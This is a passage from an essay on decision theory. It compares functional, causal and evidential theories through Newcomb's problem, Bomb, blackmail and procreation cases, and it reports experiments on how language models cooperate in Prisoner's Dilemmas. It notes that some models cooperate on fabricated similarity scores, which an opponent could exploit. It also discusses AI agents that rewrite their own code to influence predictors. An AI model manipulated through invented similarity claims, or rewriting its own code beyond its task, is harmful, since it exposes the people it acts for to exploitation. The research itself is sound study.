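The objection that there are too many correspondences is harder to answer. On most theories of computation, a machine runs a program when its physical states match the program's steps. With enough freedom in the matching, a single process can count as running many programs at once. MacAskill imagines that part of the US economy happens to match the agent's algorithm. To consider taking both boxes, the agent would then have to imagine a different economy as well as a different forecast, and the economic effects could easily outweigh a million dollars.

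Demski agreed that a satisfactory theory must rule this out and that finding one is a big challenge. But he thought other theories need facts about computation too. Anyone who believes that an organism's suffering depends on its computations must be able to say what it is computing. A causal decision theorist who takes one box because she might be the predictor's simulation relies on a similar view of the mind. Demski also suggested treating the links between computations as part of an agent's subjective beliefs, as many people treat probabilities, though he admitted that this adds another way for the agent to go wrong.

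The theory could count only simple correspondences that someone can write down without knowing what the agent will choose. That would include the French-speaking simulation and exclude the economy. But simplicity is a matter of degree, so the theory would still need a cutoff for how simple a correspondence must be.

### Neal's dilemma

In a 2026 paper, Radford Neal asks what an FDT agent should do when the predictor uses only categories, such as nationality, and what FDT adds when the predictor runs a full simulation.

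An FDT agent might take both boxes against a predictor who uses categories. But in Neal's town of Norwegians and Italians, two-boxers win an average of $201,000 and one-boxers an average of $800,000. If "Why ain'cha rich?" is a good objection to CDT, it would then be an equally good objection to FDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares could no longer defend their theory by saying that "FDT works where CDT and EDT fail".

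To take one box instead, the agent has to suppose that the strangers whose earlier choices shaped the forecast would also have chosen differently if her function had returned "take both boxes". Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

With a full simulation, the agent can take one box for causal reasons, as long as the simulation is conscious and cares about the real participant's winnings. Neal concludes that FDT is then superfluous. He allows that some simulations may be too accurate to count as a category but not accurate enough to be conscious, though he thinks we understand consciousness too poorly to say whether such cases exist. He also considers a conscious simulation that notices flaws in its surroundings and realises it is a simulation. It should take one box and the real participant should take both, so the predictor would not be very accurate.

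A supporter of FDT could accept two-boxing against a predictor that uses categories and deny that this counts against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does better in problems where the outcome depends solely on the agent's behaviour, and this predictor rewards people for being Italian. Causal theorists defend two-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem in much the same way, saying that the predictor rewards a type of person and not the act of taking one box. To accept the defence in one case and reject it in the other, the supporter has to appeal to the link between the agent's function and the forecast. One-boxers are richer in both cases, so their wealth can't establish that this link is what matters.

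Including strangers is more or less extravagant depending on why they choose alike. Neal describes a participant from Toronto who regards herself as typical and therefore thinks she has an 80% chance of choosing as most Torontonians do. The explanation might be the climate, shared genes, or a book many people bought at a Toronto bookstore. The climate might influence their choices without making them reason alike. But if the book contains an argument about Newcomb's problem, and its readers all work through it before choosing, it is less strange to imagine that they would all have chosen differently had that reasoning led to a different choice.

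FDT's advice may therefore depend on an explanation that the participant can't discover. Neal sees a great benefit of causal reasoning in that the participant doesn't need to discover it, because CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the common cause is.

Neal's argument is weaker when the agent is a computer program, a case his standard version of the problem excludes. A predictor who has a program's source code can sometimes prove what it will do without running it, as programs that cooperate by proof do with one another. The predictor then runs no simulation that the agent could mistake itself for, so a causal agent takes both boxes. The forecast still depends on what the program computes, so an FDT agent takes one box and receives the million. This is the kind of intermediate case Neal was unsure about, and it doesn't involve consciousness.

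### Likeness as a number

Two programs may also share part of their code, or have learned from much of the same data, without being copies. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) represent this partial likeness with a probability, *b*, in games where all the players have the same options and payoffs. If one player changes strategy, another makes the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keeps to the original strategy.

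A strategy is a "similarity equilibrium" if, when everyone follows it, no player expects to gain by changing. When *b* is 0, this is game theory's standard Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. When *b* is 1, the players choose the strategy that is best if everyone follows it, as Hofstadter's superrational players do.

Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose that both players are cooperating and one considers a switch to defection:

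- Keep cooperating: 3
- Defect: *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 5 = 5 − 4*b*

Switching stops helping when *b* reaches 1/2. If the players are at least that similar, the risk that the other player will also defect outweighs the chance of exploiting them.

This threshold applies to a player who switches to defecting every time. A player could instead defect with some smaller probability *e*, knowing that the other may adopt the same policy. The expected gain is

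*e* × (2 − 3*b* − *be*)

If *b* is 0.6, always defecting loses 0.4, but defecting one time in six gains about 0.017. Mutual cooperation is stable against every such change only when *b* is at least 2/3. When *b* is exactly 1/2, in equilibrium each player cooperates two-thirds of the time.

Kundu and colleagues mostly use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which avoid this complication. Defecting then gains exactly 1 whatever the other player does, so the threshold is 1/2 for both partial and complete defection. They also consider the payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0 used earlier for timeless decision theory. The threshold is then 1/5, just as a timeless agent needed a 20% chance of facing the same computation before it would cooperate.

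Adding a player doesn't necessarily raise the threshold. In another of their games, three players each decide whether to put one unit into a common pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. Everyone contributes in equilibrium once *b* is above 1/2, the same threshold as in their Prisoner's Dilemma. But some games have no similarity equilibrium for values of *b* between 0 and 1.

Using a number helps with MacAskill's complaint about sudden changes, because the value of each option now varies gradually with *b*. But *b* measures how likely the other player is to do the same thing without showing why. Two players might have a high *b* because they run the same code or because they grew up in the same town. An evidential agent can use *b* in either case, while an FDT agent must first know how much of it comes from shared computation. Kundu and colleagues accept that a causal theorist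 who sees the similarity as mere correlation would defect at every value of *b*. They offer the equilibrium mainly as a description of how language models behave, and doubt that they can settle whether ideally rational agents would follow it.

### An experiment with nine language models

To test that description, Kundu and colleagues asked nine language models to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma and get as many points for themselves as they could. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was similar to its own by some percentage, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They collected ten decisions from each model at each level, and also ran the game without mentioning similarity.

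| Model | No mention of similarity | With a similarity figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Almost always defect | Always defect at 0%; switch to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Almost always defects | Defects at every level, including 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Almost always defects | Cooperates most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of cases, then falls back to 0% |
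| GPT-4o | Mixes the two | Mixes the two, with cooperation rising slowly |

The models' written reasoning helps explain these differences. At 100% similarity, GPT 5.4 mini wrote that defecting has a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and that both players will defect because they reason the same way. It used the similarity to predict the other player but not to compare its own options, much like Bob, the causal theorist in Yudkowsky's example. Qwen found that cooperating has a higher payoff above 50% similarity, using almost the same calculation as the one for a switch to defection.

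Kundu and colleagues had another language model classify the reasons. The players' own payoffs mattered at every level of similarity, while concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational reasoning became more common as the similarity figure rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. The models therefore seem to have cooperated largely to earn themselves more points, not out of generosity.

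Changing the payoffs had roughly the effect that the theory predicts. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefits of cooperation enough to lower the theoretical threshold to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once similarity reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. GPT 5.4 mini still always defected.

Other results fit the theory less well. Telling a model that another agent is 20% different should have the same effect as saying it is 80% similar. But when the prompt described differences, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In the three-player game, where the theoretical threshold is still 50%, only Gemini contributed at high rates at 60% similarity and above. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more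 than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku didn't contribute at all.

Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated at high scores even when Kundu and colleagues told them that the scores came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which reveal nothing about how an agent makes decisions. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the scores as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time at a score of 100%. A dishonest opponent could exploit this by inventing a high score and then defecting.

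Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores for five of the models, based on how often they gave the same answers to existing tests. In the game that followed, each player earned 1 if both defected and 2 if both cooperated. The models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, differed so much that they nearly always defected and earned 1.02 on average. They agreed more often on moral dilemmas, and with scores based on those they earned 1.73.

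When the models instead read one another's answers and reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam and judged the similarity themselves, they rated it much higher and earned 1.62. The players were no more alike than before, so the extra cooperation came entirely from measuring similarity differently. Agreement on moral dilemmas or exam questions is also weak evidence that two agents will make the same choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the models barely distinguished relevant tests from irrelevant ones.

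### What models think of the theories

Caspar Oesterheld and several colleagues developed a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, some testing whether a model understands the theories and others asking what it would do. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* describes their 2024 finding that models were more likely to take one box if they understood decision theory better or did better on general tests. The post also retested models from early 2026 on Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion problem and Sleeping Beauty, and its title gives the results. FDT recommends taking one box and smoking, but an evidential agent who accepts the tickle defence would do the same.

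Anthropic found a similar pattern in 2026 when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, reporting that more capable models had attitudes "more favorable to EDT" (quoted in Kundu et al.). It later found the same pattern with Claude Fable 5. But most of the questions don't distinguish EDT from FDT, so the results are better evidence that capable models reject CDT than that they accept EDT.

Some of the questions also measure more than a preference between theories. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes one in which an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will follow CDT more closely than EDT, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as favouring CDT, but a model that preferred EDT might also think a warning unnecessary.

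These experiments show how models choose, which doesn't settle how they should choose. If capable models increasingly favour one-boxing, they may have found better reasons for it or picked it up from their training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* shows that training can change a model's views on decision theory. Kimi K2.6 was one of the six models that cooperated after learning that their opponent was similar. After training on Prisoner's Dilemmas against a twin with reinforcement learning, which rewards some actions over others, it was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct theory.

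## Whether to judge acts or policies

Causal theorists judge an act by what it brings about in the situation the agent is already in, so they aren't persuaded that one-boxing is rational just because one-boxers end up richer. Supporters of TDT and its successors judge an act by the results of the policy it belongs to, including how other people respond to an agent with that policy.

### What the one-boxer's money shows

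Gibbard and Harper gave the standard causal reply to "Why ain'cha rich?" in 1978. If someone predicts behaviour well and pays people for being predictably irrational, they wrote, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". James Joyce later made a similar point with two characters, Irene, who refuses the extra $1,000, and Rachel, who takes it. Rachel admits she wishes she were more like Irene, but she says she is wishing for Irene's options and still thinks anyone in either position should take the extra money.

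Yudkowsky asks what Rachel would have to change to get those options. She doesn't need Irene's genes, upbringing or way of reasoning. She would get the million if she took one box for any reason, even because "one" comes before "two" in the alphabet. He concludes that the predictor rewards the decision to take one box and isn't prejudiced against rational people.

He accepts that some problems reward a particular way of thinking. In his Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence that can read your mind offers you box A, with $1,000, or box B, with $2,000. It will kill your daughter unless you choose whichever box comes first in the alphabet, without considering the consequences. Taking box A to save her doesn't work, because then you are considering the consequences. An AI that could edit its own code would do well to add an exception for this one choice, but that doesn't make choosing alphabetically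 rational.

Yudkowsky therefore counts a problem as a fair test only if it is "decision-determined". In such a problem, the payoffs can depend on what the agent chooses, or on what it will choose later in the same problem, but not on its genes, its name or how it reaches its decision. Newcomb's problem meets this condition even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Nozick's original version doesn't, because his predictor penalises people who decide by tossing a coin.

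A record of past results can't show that a problem is fair. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, everyone who took vaccine A was sick for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was sick for a month. People with a certain gene would have been sick for only a day after vaccine B, but none of them had taken it. Each vaccine has always led to the same result, yet the right choice depends on whether a person has the gene. So we need to know how a problem produces its payoffs to judge whether it is fair.

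CDT does as well as any theory in a narrower class of problems, where payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed. For the wider class of decision-determined problems, Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria, who works out what each type of chooser can expect to receive and makes the most rewarding choice. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers expect $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, so Gloria takes one box. No agent can do better on average than Gloria in such a problem if she fully understands it, and Yudkowsky designed TDT to make the same choices she does.

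Gloria's success can't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky defined her to meet his own standard of success. Schwarz points out that causal theorists would define fairness differently and call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff depends on the contents of box B, which the agent can't control when she chooses. He thinks the sense in which FDT agents do better in fair problems is "tailored to FDT". Yudkowsky's definition of fairness does answer the charge that the predictor punishes rationality, but it doesn't show that an agent should choose by asking what agents who choose as she does receive.

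The definition also deals with some simpler counterexamples. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor who gives a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and nothing to anyone who would take one. If the agent never faces Newcomb's problem, the prize depends on a choice she never makes, so the case isn't decision-determined. If she faces both predictors, two-boxing brings her $1,001,000 in total and one-boxing $1,000,000, so an FDT agent who knew about both predictors would take both boxes.

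### Binding oneself in advance

Supporters of policies also point out that a causal agent would choose a different policy for itself if it could choose early enough. Yudkowsky compares this with the Allais paradox, in which many people make two choices that conflict:

- They prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500.
- They prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400.

The second choice is the same as the first, except that the person has only a 34% chance of getting to play. Suppose a die roll at noon determines whether the game goes ahead, and a switch controls which gamble the person will face. Someone with these preferences would pay a penny before noon to set the switch to the $2,500 gamble. If the game went ahead, they would pay another penny to set it back.

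A causal theorist can deny that Newcomb's problem reveals any such change of mind. A causal agent prefers more money to less both before and after the prediction. It treats the two decisions differently only because the earlier one can influence the predictor.

Yudkowsky replies that an evidential agent could make a similar excuse in Newcomb's Soda. Before the trial, she would bind herself to eat vanilla, because that resolution isn't evidence of which soda she will drink. Once the ice cream arrives, she prefers chocolate. She could say that her early and late decisions differ as evidence, just as the causal agent says that his differ in their effects. Yudkowsky rejects both excuses because the payoff for a given choice is the same whenever the agent decides. But a causal theorist has a reason to accept only his own excuse, since he thinks agents should base decisions on their effects rather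 than on evidence of good fortune.

If a causal agent can edit its own code and expects a predictor to examine it tomorrow, it will add an exception for Newcomb's problem today, unless it values causal reasoning for its own sake. In many problems, causal and evidential agents would choose functional decision theory (FDT) for their future selves, while an FDT agent would keep it. Abram Demski, in the discussion below *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, considers this an important difference between the theories.

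However, the causal agent doesn't turn itself into an FDT agent. Suppose that it rewrites itself at noon on Monday. It may later meet predictors who examined its code before noon and others who examined it afterwards. It considers two rules:

- Always take one box.
- Take one box only if the predictor examined the code after noon.

The rules have the same results with later predictors. With earlier ones, the agent reasons as it did in Retro Blackmail, that new code can't affect a prediction based on the old code, so it adopts the second rule. A good predictor who saw the old code can foresee this and leaves box B empty. If the predictors make no mistakes, the agents receive:

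| | Prediction made before noon | Prediction made after noon |
|---|---|---|
| Causal agent that never rewrites itself | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Causal agent that rewrites itself at noon | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Timeless agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Yudkowsky writes that a causal agent who resolves to do whatever Gloria would do "transforms herself wholly into Gloria". This is true only for predictions made after the resolution. The argument from self-modification therefore gives a causal agent a reason to change how it treats future predictors, but not to adopt all of TDT. The difference is unlikely to matter to a person nobody has yet studied closely, but it could matter a great deal to a program if others have kept copies of its old code.

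MacAskill thinks causal theorists can approve of good dispositions without changing their view of acts. He distinguishes the standard that makes an act right from the procedure a person should use to choose. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but players also follow rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. His "global" version of CDT evaluates acts, rules and characters separately by their effects. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though it is better to be a cooperative person, for example because others can recognise cooperators. When the cooperative person cooperates, she acts irrationally because of a disposition it was rational to have.

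Demski replies that distinguishing these levels doesn't remove the conflict between them. He thinks the best procedure should lead to the best policies, and the best policies to the best acts. MacAskill can accept the conflict, as causal theorists have long done, but his theory then implies that people should become the kind of person who doesn't follow it when choosing acts.

Schwarz suggests giving a causal agent different preferences. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin, each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. Suppose that one twin cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own, and so adds the two sentences together:

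| | Other twin silent | Other twin confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| Confess | 10 years | 10 years |

Staying silent is never worse and may be better, so she stays silent for causal reasons. Similarly, blackmailers will leave alone anyone they know is too proud to pay. Schwarz would build agents like these for a world like ours. They would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks people almost never face it. His proposal explains how evolution could favour cooperation without favouring FDT. It doesn't help purely selfish agents, and he grants that they might do better over a lifetime with FDT.

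### The bomb

MacAskill designed a case called Bomb to show what can go wrong when an agent follows a good policy. The agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb there only if the simulation took the right-hand box. The predictor had an error rate of one in a trillion trillion and left a note saying she expected the agent to take the right-hand box. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

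Under CDT and EDT, she pays $100 and lives. Under FDT, MacAskill argues, she takes the left-hand box and burns to death. If her function returned "Left", the simulation would also have chosen Left, and there would almost certainly have been no bomb. Let *V* be the cost of burning to death, in dollars. The average costs of the two policies are:

- Left, even on seeing the bomb: *V* / 10²⁴
- Right, on seeing the bomb: about $100

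Left has the lower cost unless *V* is more than $100 trillion trillion. An FDT agent who valued her life at more than that would take Right, but few people behave as though they value their lives that much. Someone who drives across town to save $100 accepts a far larger risk of death than Left carries.

MacAskill thinks FDT breaks a basic rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this rule, an agent who knows what state the world is in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest utility. His critics answered that the rule also implies that Parfit's hitchhiker should not pay the driver once he is safely in the city.

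One of them adds a case with smaller stakes, in which a predictor offers to bet on a fair coin, paying you $2 if you win and asking you for $1 if you lose. Nothing forces either of you to pay, and the predictor pays you after a win only if he predicts that you would have paid after a loss. Someone who would pay gains $0.50 on average. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs refuses to pay after losing, so they never collect anything. These cases show that following the rule can leave you worse off, though causal theorists already accept that rational acts sometimes come from unprofitable dispositions.

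Wei Dai pointed out that Bomb doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty left-hand box, the forecast depends only on what the real agent would do if there were no bomb, so under UDT the real agent takes Right when she sees a bomb, and lives. MacAskill's objection applies only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb.

In that version, she may be the simulation herself. If she is, taking Left saves the real person $100 and burns nobody. Suppose she cares about the real person. If she expects to choose Left, the real person would almost never see a bomb, so she is almost certainly the simulation, and causal reasoning supports Left. If she expects to choose Right, the real person almost always sees a bomb too, so she is about as likely to be real as simulated, and causal reasoning supports Right. CDT can therefore support either choice, depending on what she expects to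 do.

Dai concedes that Bomb works as an objection if the agent cares only about herself. She can reason that her choice doesn't matter to her if she is a simulation, and that Left will kill her if she is real. UDT can't represent this preference, since it doesn't let an agent give special weight to its own position in the world. Another reader replied that, before opening her eyes, even this agent would have committed herself to taking Left. Dai answered that she hadn't done so, and that he didn't know how to show that taking Right was wrong. Bentham's Bulldog avoids the question by stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent knows she is real.

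### Whether the odds matter to someone who sees the bomb

In the discussion below MacAskill's critique, Demski compares the FDT agent to a gambler who accepts a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and loses. The gambler's bad luck doesn't show that the bet was foolish. Another defender says MacAskill's objection is like calling the passengers on a crashed plane stupid for boarding it. On this view, we should judge a decision theory by how well its followers can expect to do before they know whether they will be unlucky.

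The comparisons support the policy, but they leave out that the agent in Bomb can still save herself for $100. The gambler has already lost, and the passengers can no longer avoid the crash. If a passenger found a parachute, the good odds she had when she bought her ticket would give her no reason not to use it.

A defender could answer that being willing to use a parachute doesn't cause a plane to crash, whereas this predictor does leave bombs for people who would take Right. So the agent had good reason to want to be someone who takes Left. But the predictor died long ago, and she gains nothing by taking Left now. The defender must also assume that she should evaluate her act by what she knew before she saw the bomb.

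Demski accepts that premise. He says an agent should maximise expected utility using the probabilities that define the problem, before any observation. MacAskill objects that this would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches but have since found that you prefer hummus. Your old probabilities would still favour avocado. Demski replies that the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer, which uses the new information. Choosing the best policy leads to a different act from ordinary updating only in special cases such as Bomb.

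He also puts the disagreement in game-theoretic terms. A UDT agent picks the best strategy for the whole game, while a causal agent requires each part of the strategy to be best from that point onward. This makes the standard precise for single-player games, but it doesn't give someone facing the bomb a reason to apply it.

Schwarz prefers a test that compares how theories do across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. By this test, seeing a bomb counts as much as seeing an empty box, and he thinks selfish causal agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He acknowledges he can't prove this is the right test. The argument about rarity assumes that common situations should count for more, which the two sides dispute.

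One reader suspected that the story exploits people's poor intuitions about tiny risks, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. The fine makes the case less frightening, but the agent still knowingly loses $1,000 to avoid paying $100.

### Schwarz's two cases

Schwarz describes a blackmail case with the same structure as Bomb. You have done something that would ruin you if people found out, and you can keep it secret by paying $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you will never face anything like this again. If ruin would cost you $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing as long as the blackmailer targets fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", he writes, though he grants that FDT's supporters have the opposite intuition.

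A LessWrong user replied that you might be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning, whose refusal will persuade him to leave the real you alone. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself. The user's reply has some force if the blackmailer runs a conscious simulation of you. But if he only reasons about what you would do, there is no simulated person you could be.

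Schwarz's other case, Procreation, is harder for a defender to dismiss as rare. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that a happy life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 60, and never existing 0. Let *d* be the probability that his father would also have remained childless if FDT had recommended it. An FDT agent compares:

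- FDT recommends having children: 60
- FDT recommends remaining childless: 100 × (1 − *d*)

If *d* is more than 0.4, he has children and is miserable. A causal agent with the same father remains childless and is happy.

Nobody in this problem has made an unlikely mistake. FDT fathers have children, and their FDT sons grow up to make the same miserable choice. An engineer who wanted to give one of these sons the best possible life would design him to remain childless, since the son's design can't affect whether his father had him. The usual argument for good dispositions therefore counts against FDT here.

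A reader defended FDT by pointing out that if every man in the family had chosen not to have children, none of them would exist. This is a reason for the family as a whole to follow FDT, but the man is deciding only for himself. Schwarz replied that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

A defender might instead say that the problem isn't decision-determined. Staying childless conflicts with the man's existence only if he uses the same decision function as his father, so the choice is safe for a son who follows causal decision theory but not for one who follows FDT. However, this time no predictor is rewarding or punishing anyone for their way of thinking. The FDT son is worse off because he counts his father's decision as a consequence of his own.

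### Imposing a theory on a whole population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often say one theory does better than another without defining "better". He proposes a measure that a policy-maker might ask about: the average utility people would have if schools or laws could make everyone follow decision theory *d*. He writes this average as E(U(d)).

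Sjölander compares EDT and CDT with his own "personal decision theory", under which an agent maximises her own expected utility instead of the average for people in general. Suppose that 70% of people would be better off smoking and 30% not smoking, and that each person gets a utility of 1 for the better choice and 0 for the worse. Under CDT as he defines it, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.7, whereas under personal decision theory everyone makes the choice that suits them and the average is 1. He proves that, under two conditions, personal decision theory is always best by this measure and CDT does at least as well as EDT. The conditions are that people have correct beliefs of the kind their theory uses, and that the theory affects their utility only through their acts.

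This result helps answer an argument from Bentham's Bulldog, who points out that evidential agents may end up healthiest in the smoking lesion problem because they are less likely to smoke. If average results decide which theory is right, EDT would then beat FDT. But making everyone follow EDT wouldn't remove anyone's lesion. It would only stop people from enjoying a harmless habit, so EDT does worse than CDT by Sjölander's measure.

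In Newcomb's problem, a theory can also affect utility by changing the prediction. Let *x* be the small sum and *z* the large one. If everyone followed CDT, they would take both boxes, and if everyone followed EDT, they would take one, provided that the predictor is accurate enough. Write *y* for the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing under each theory. The averages are:

- CDT: *x* + *z*(1 − *y*_CDT)
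- EDT: *z*(1 − *y*_EDT)

Imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing by Δ = *y*_CDT − *y*_EDT. CDT does better than EDT by *x* − *z*Δ, which is positive if Δ is less than *x*/*z*. With the usual sums, *x*/*z* is 0.001.

Neal's town of Norwegians and Italians shows why this differs from comparing one-boxers with two-boxers. One-boxers there win $599,000 more on average. But if the predictor kept filling boxes by nationality whatever theory people followed, Δ would be 0, and everyone would earn $1,000 more if CDT were imposed than if EDT were. If the predictor instead simulated each person perfectly, Δ would be 1, and everyone would earn $999,000 more under EDT.

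Sjölander doesn't evaluate FDT, but he assumes that the predictor responds in the same way to any two theories that lead everyone to the same act. On that assumption, FDT would do as well as the better theory in both versions of the town, since an FDT agent takes both boxes when the forecast depends on nationality and one box when it depends on a simulation. This is better evidence for FDT than the wealth of one-boxers, because it doesn't count advantages that a theory's followers already had in the theory's favor.

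Sometimes a theory that tells people to randomise does better still. If everyone takes both boxes with probability *p*, and the predictor expects two-boxing with probability *p*², the average payoff is highest when *p* is 0.0005, at $1,000,000.25.

The measure changes everyone's theory at once, so it can't always be used to decide what an individual should do. In Neal's impersonal problem, the predictor fills every box if most people take only one. Imposing a one-boxing theory would give everyone $1,000,000, and imposing a two-boxing theory would give them $1,000. But in a large population of one-boxers, a single person could take both boxes and gain $1,000 without affecting the prediction. A policy-maker therefore has a reason to teach one-boxing even if an individual has a reason to take both boxes. The measure doesn't settle Bomb either, because it averages over everyone who follows a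 theory, and those who see a bomb and take Left barely affect the average.

### The debate in the summer of 2026

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a version of Bomb in which the terrible choice is common. Everyone in the world is asleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes you only if he expects you to cut off your own leg thirty years later, for no benefit. Let *W* be the value of waking up and *L* the cost of losing the leg. The policies are worth:

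- Cut off the leg: 0.999 × (*W* − *L*)
- Keep the leg: 0.001 × *W*

FDT recommends cutting off the leg unless losing it would be almost as bad as waking up was good. Nearly everyone who follows this policy and wakes up will have to cut off a leg, so a defender can't say that the situation almost never arises. He could say that these people got thirty years of life because of their policy, just as Parfit's hitchhiker was rescued because of his. But many people would pay the driver out of gratitude or because they had promised, and neither reason applies to cutting off a leg.

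Bentham's Bulldog grants that it can be useful to have such a disposition, but says that decision theories are about which acts are rational, not about how to program an AI. Most academic philosophers understand the subject this way, but this view assumes an answer to the question of whether acts or policies should come first. Bentham's Bulldog also reports that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. The post originally listed Ben Levinstein as the one exception, but a correction says that he doesn't accept it either.

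Some defenders responded in July by giving up the claim that taking the fatal box is rational when the agent sees the bomb, and presented FDT as a theory of commitment. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit to refusing blackmail before a blackmailer makes his prediction, so we could commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Someone who has done this will act much like an FDT agent without having to believe that each act is rational when the time comes. But a causal agent has reason to make this commitment only for predictions that nobody has made yet, and it will work only if she can keep it when she sees the bomb.

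Another response treated Bomb as a game between a company and an extortionist who loses money by attacking companies that refuse to pay. As in Mechanical Blackmail, a policy of refusing prevents nearly all attacks but harms the company when the extortionist misjudges it. Many people would find this policy sensible. But a real company's refusal also discourages future extortionists, whereas MacAskill's agent is the last person in the universe and has no one to discourage.
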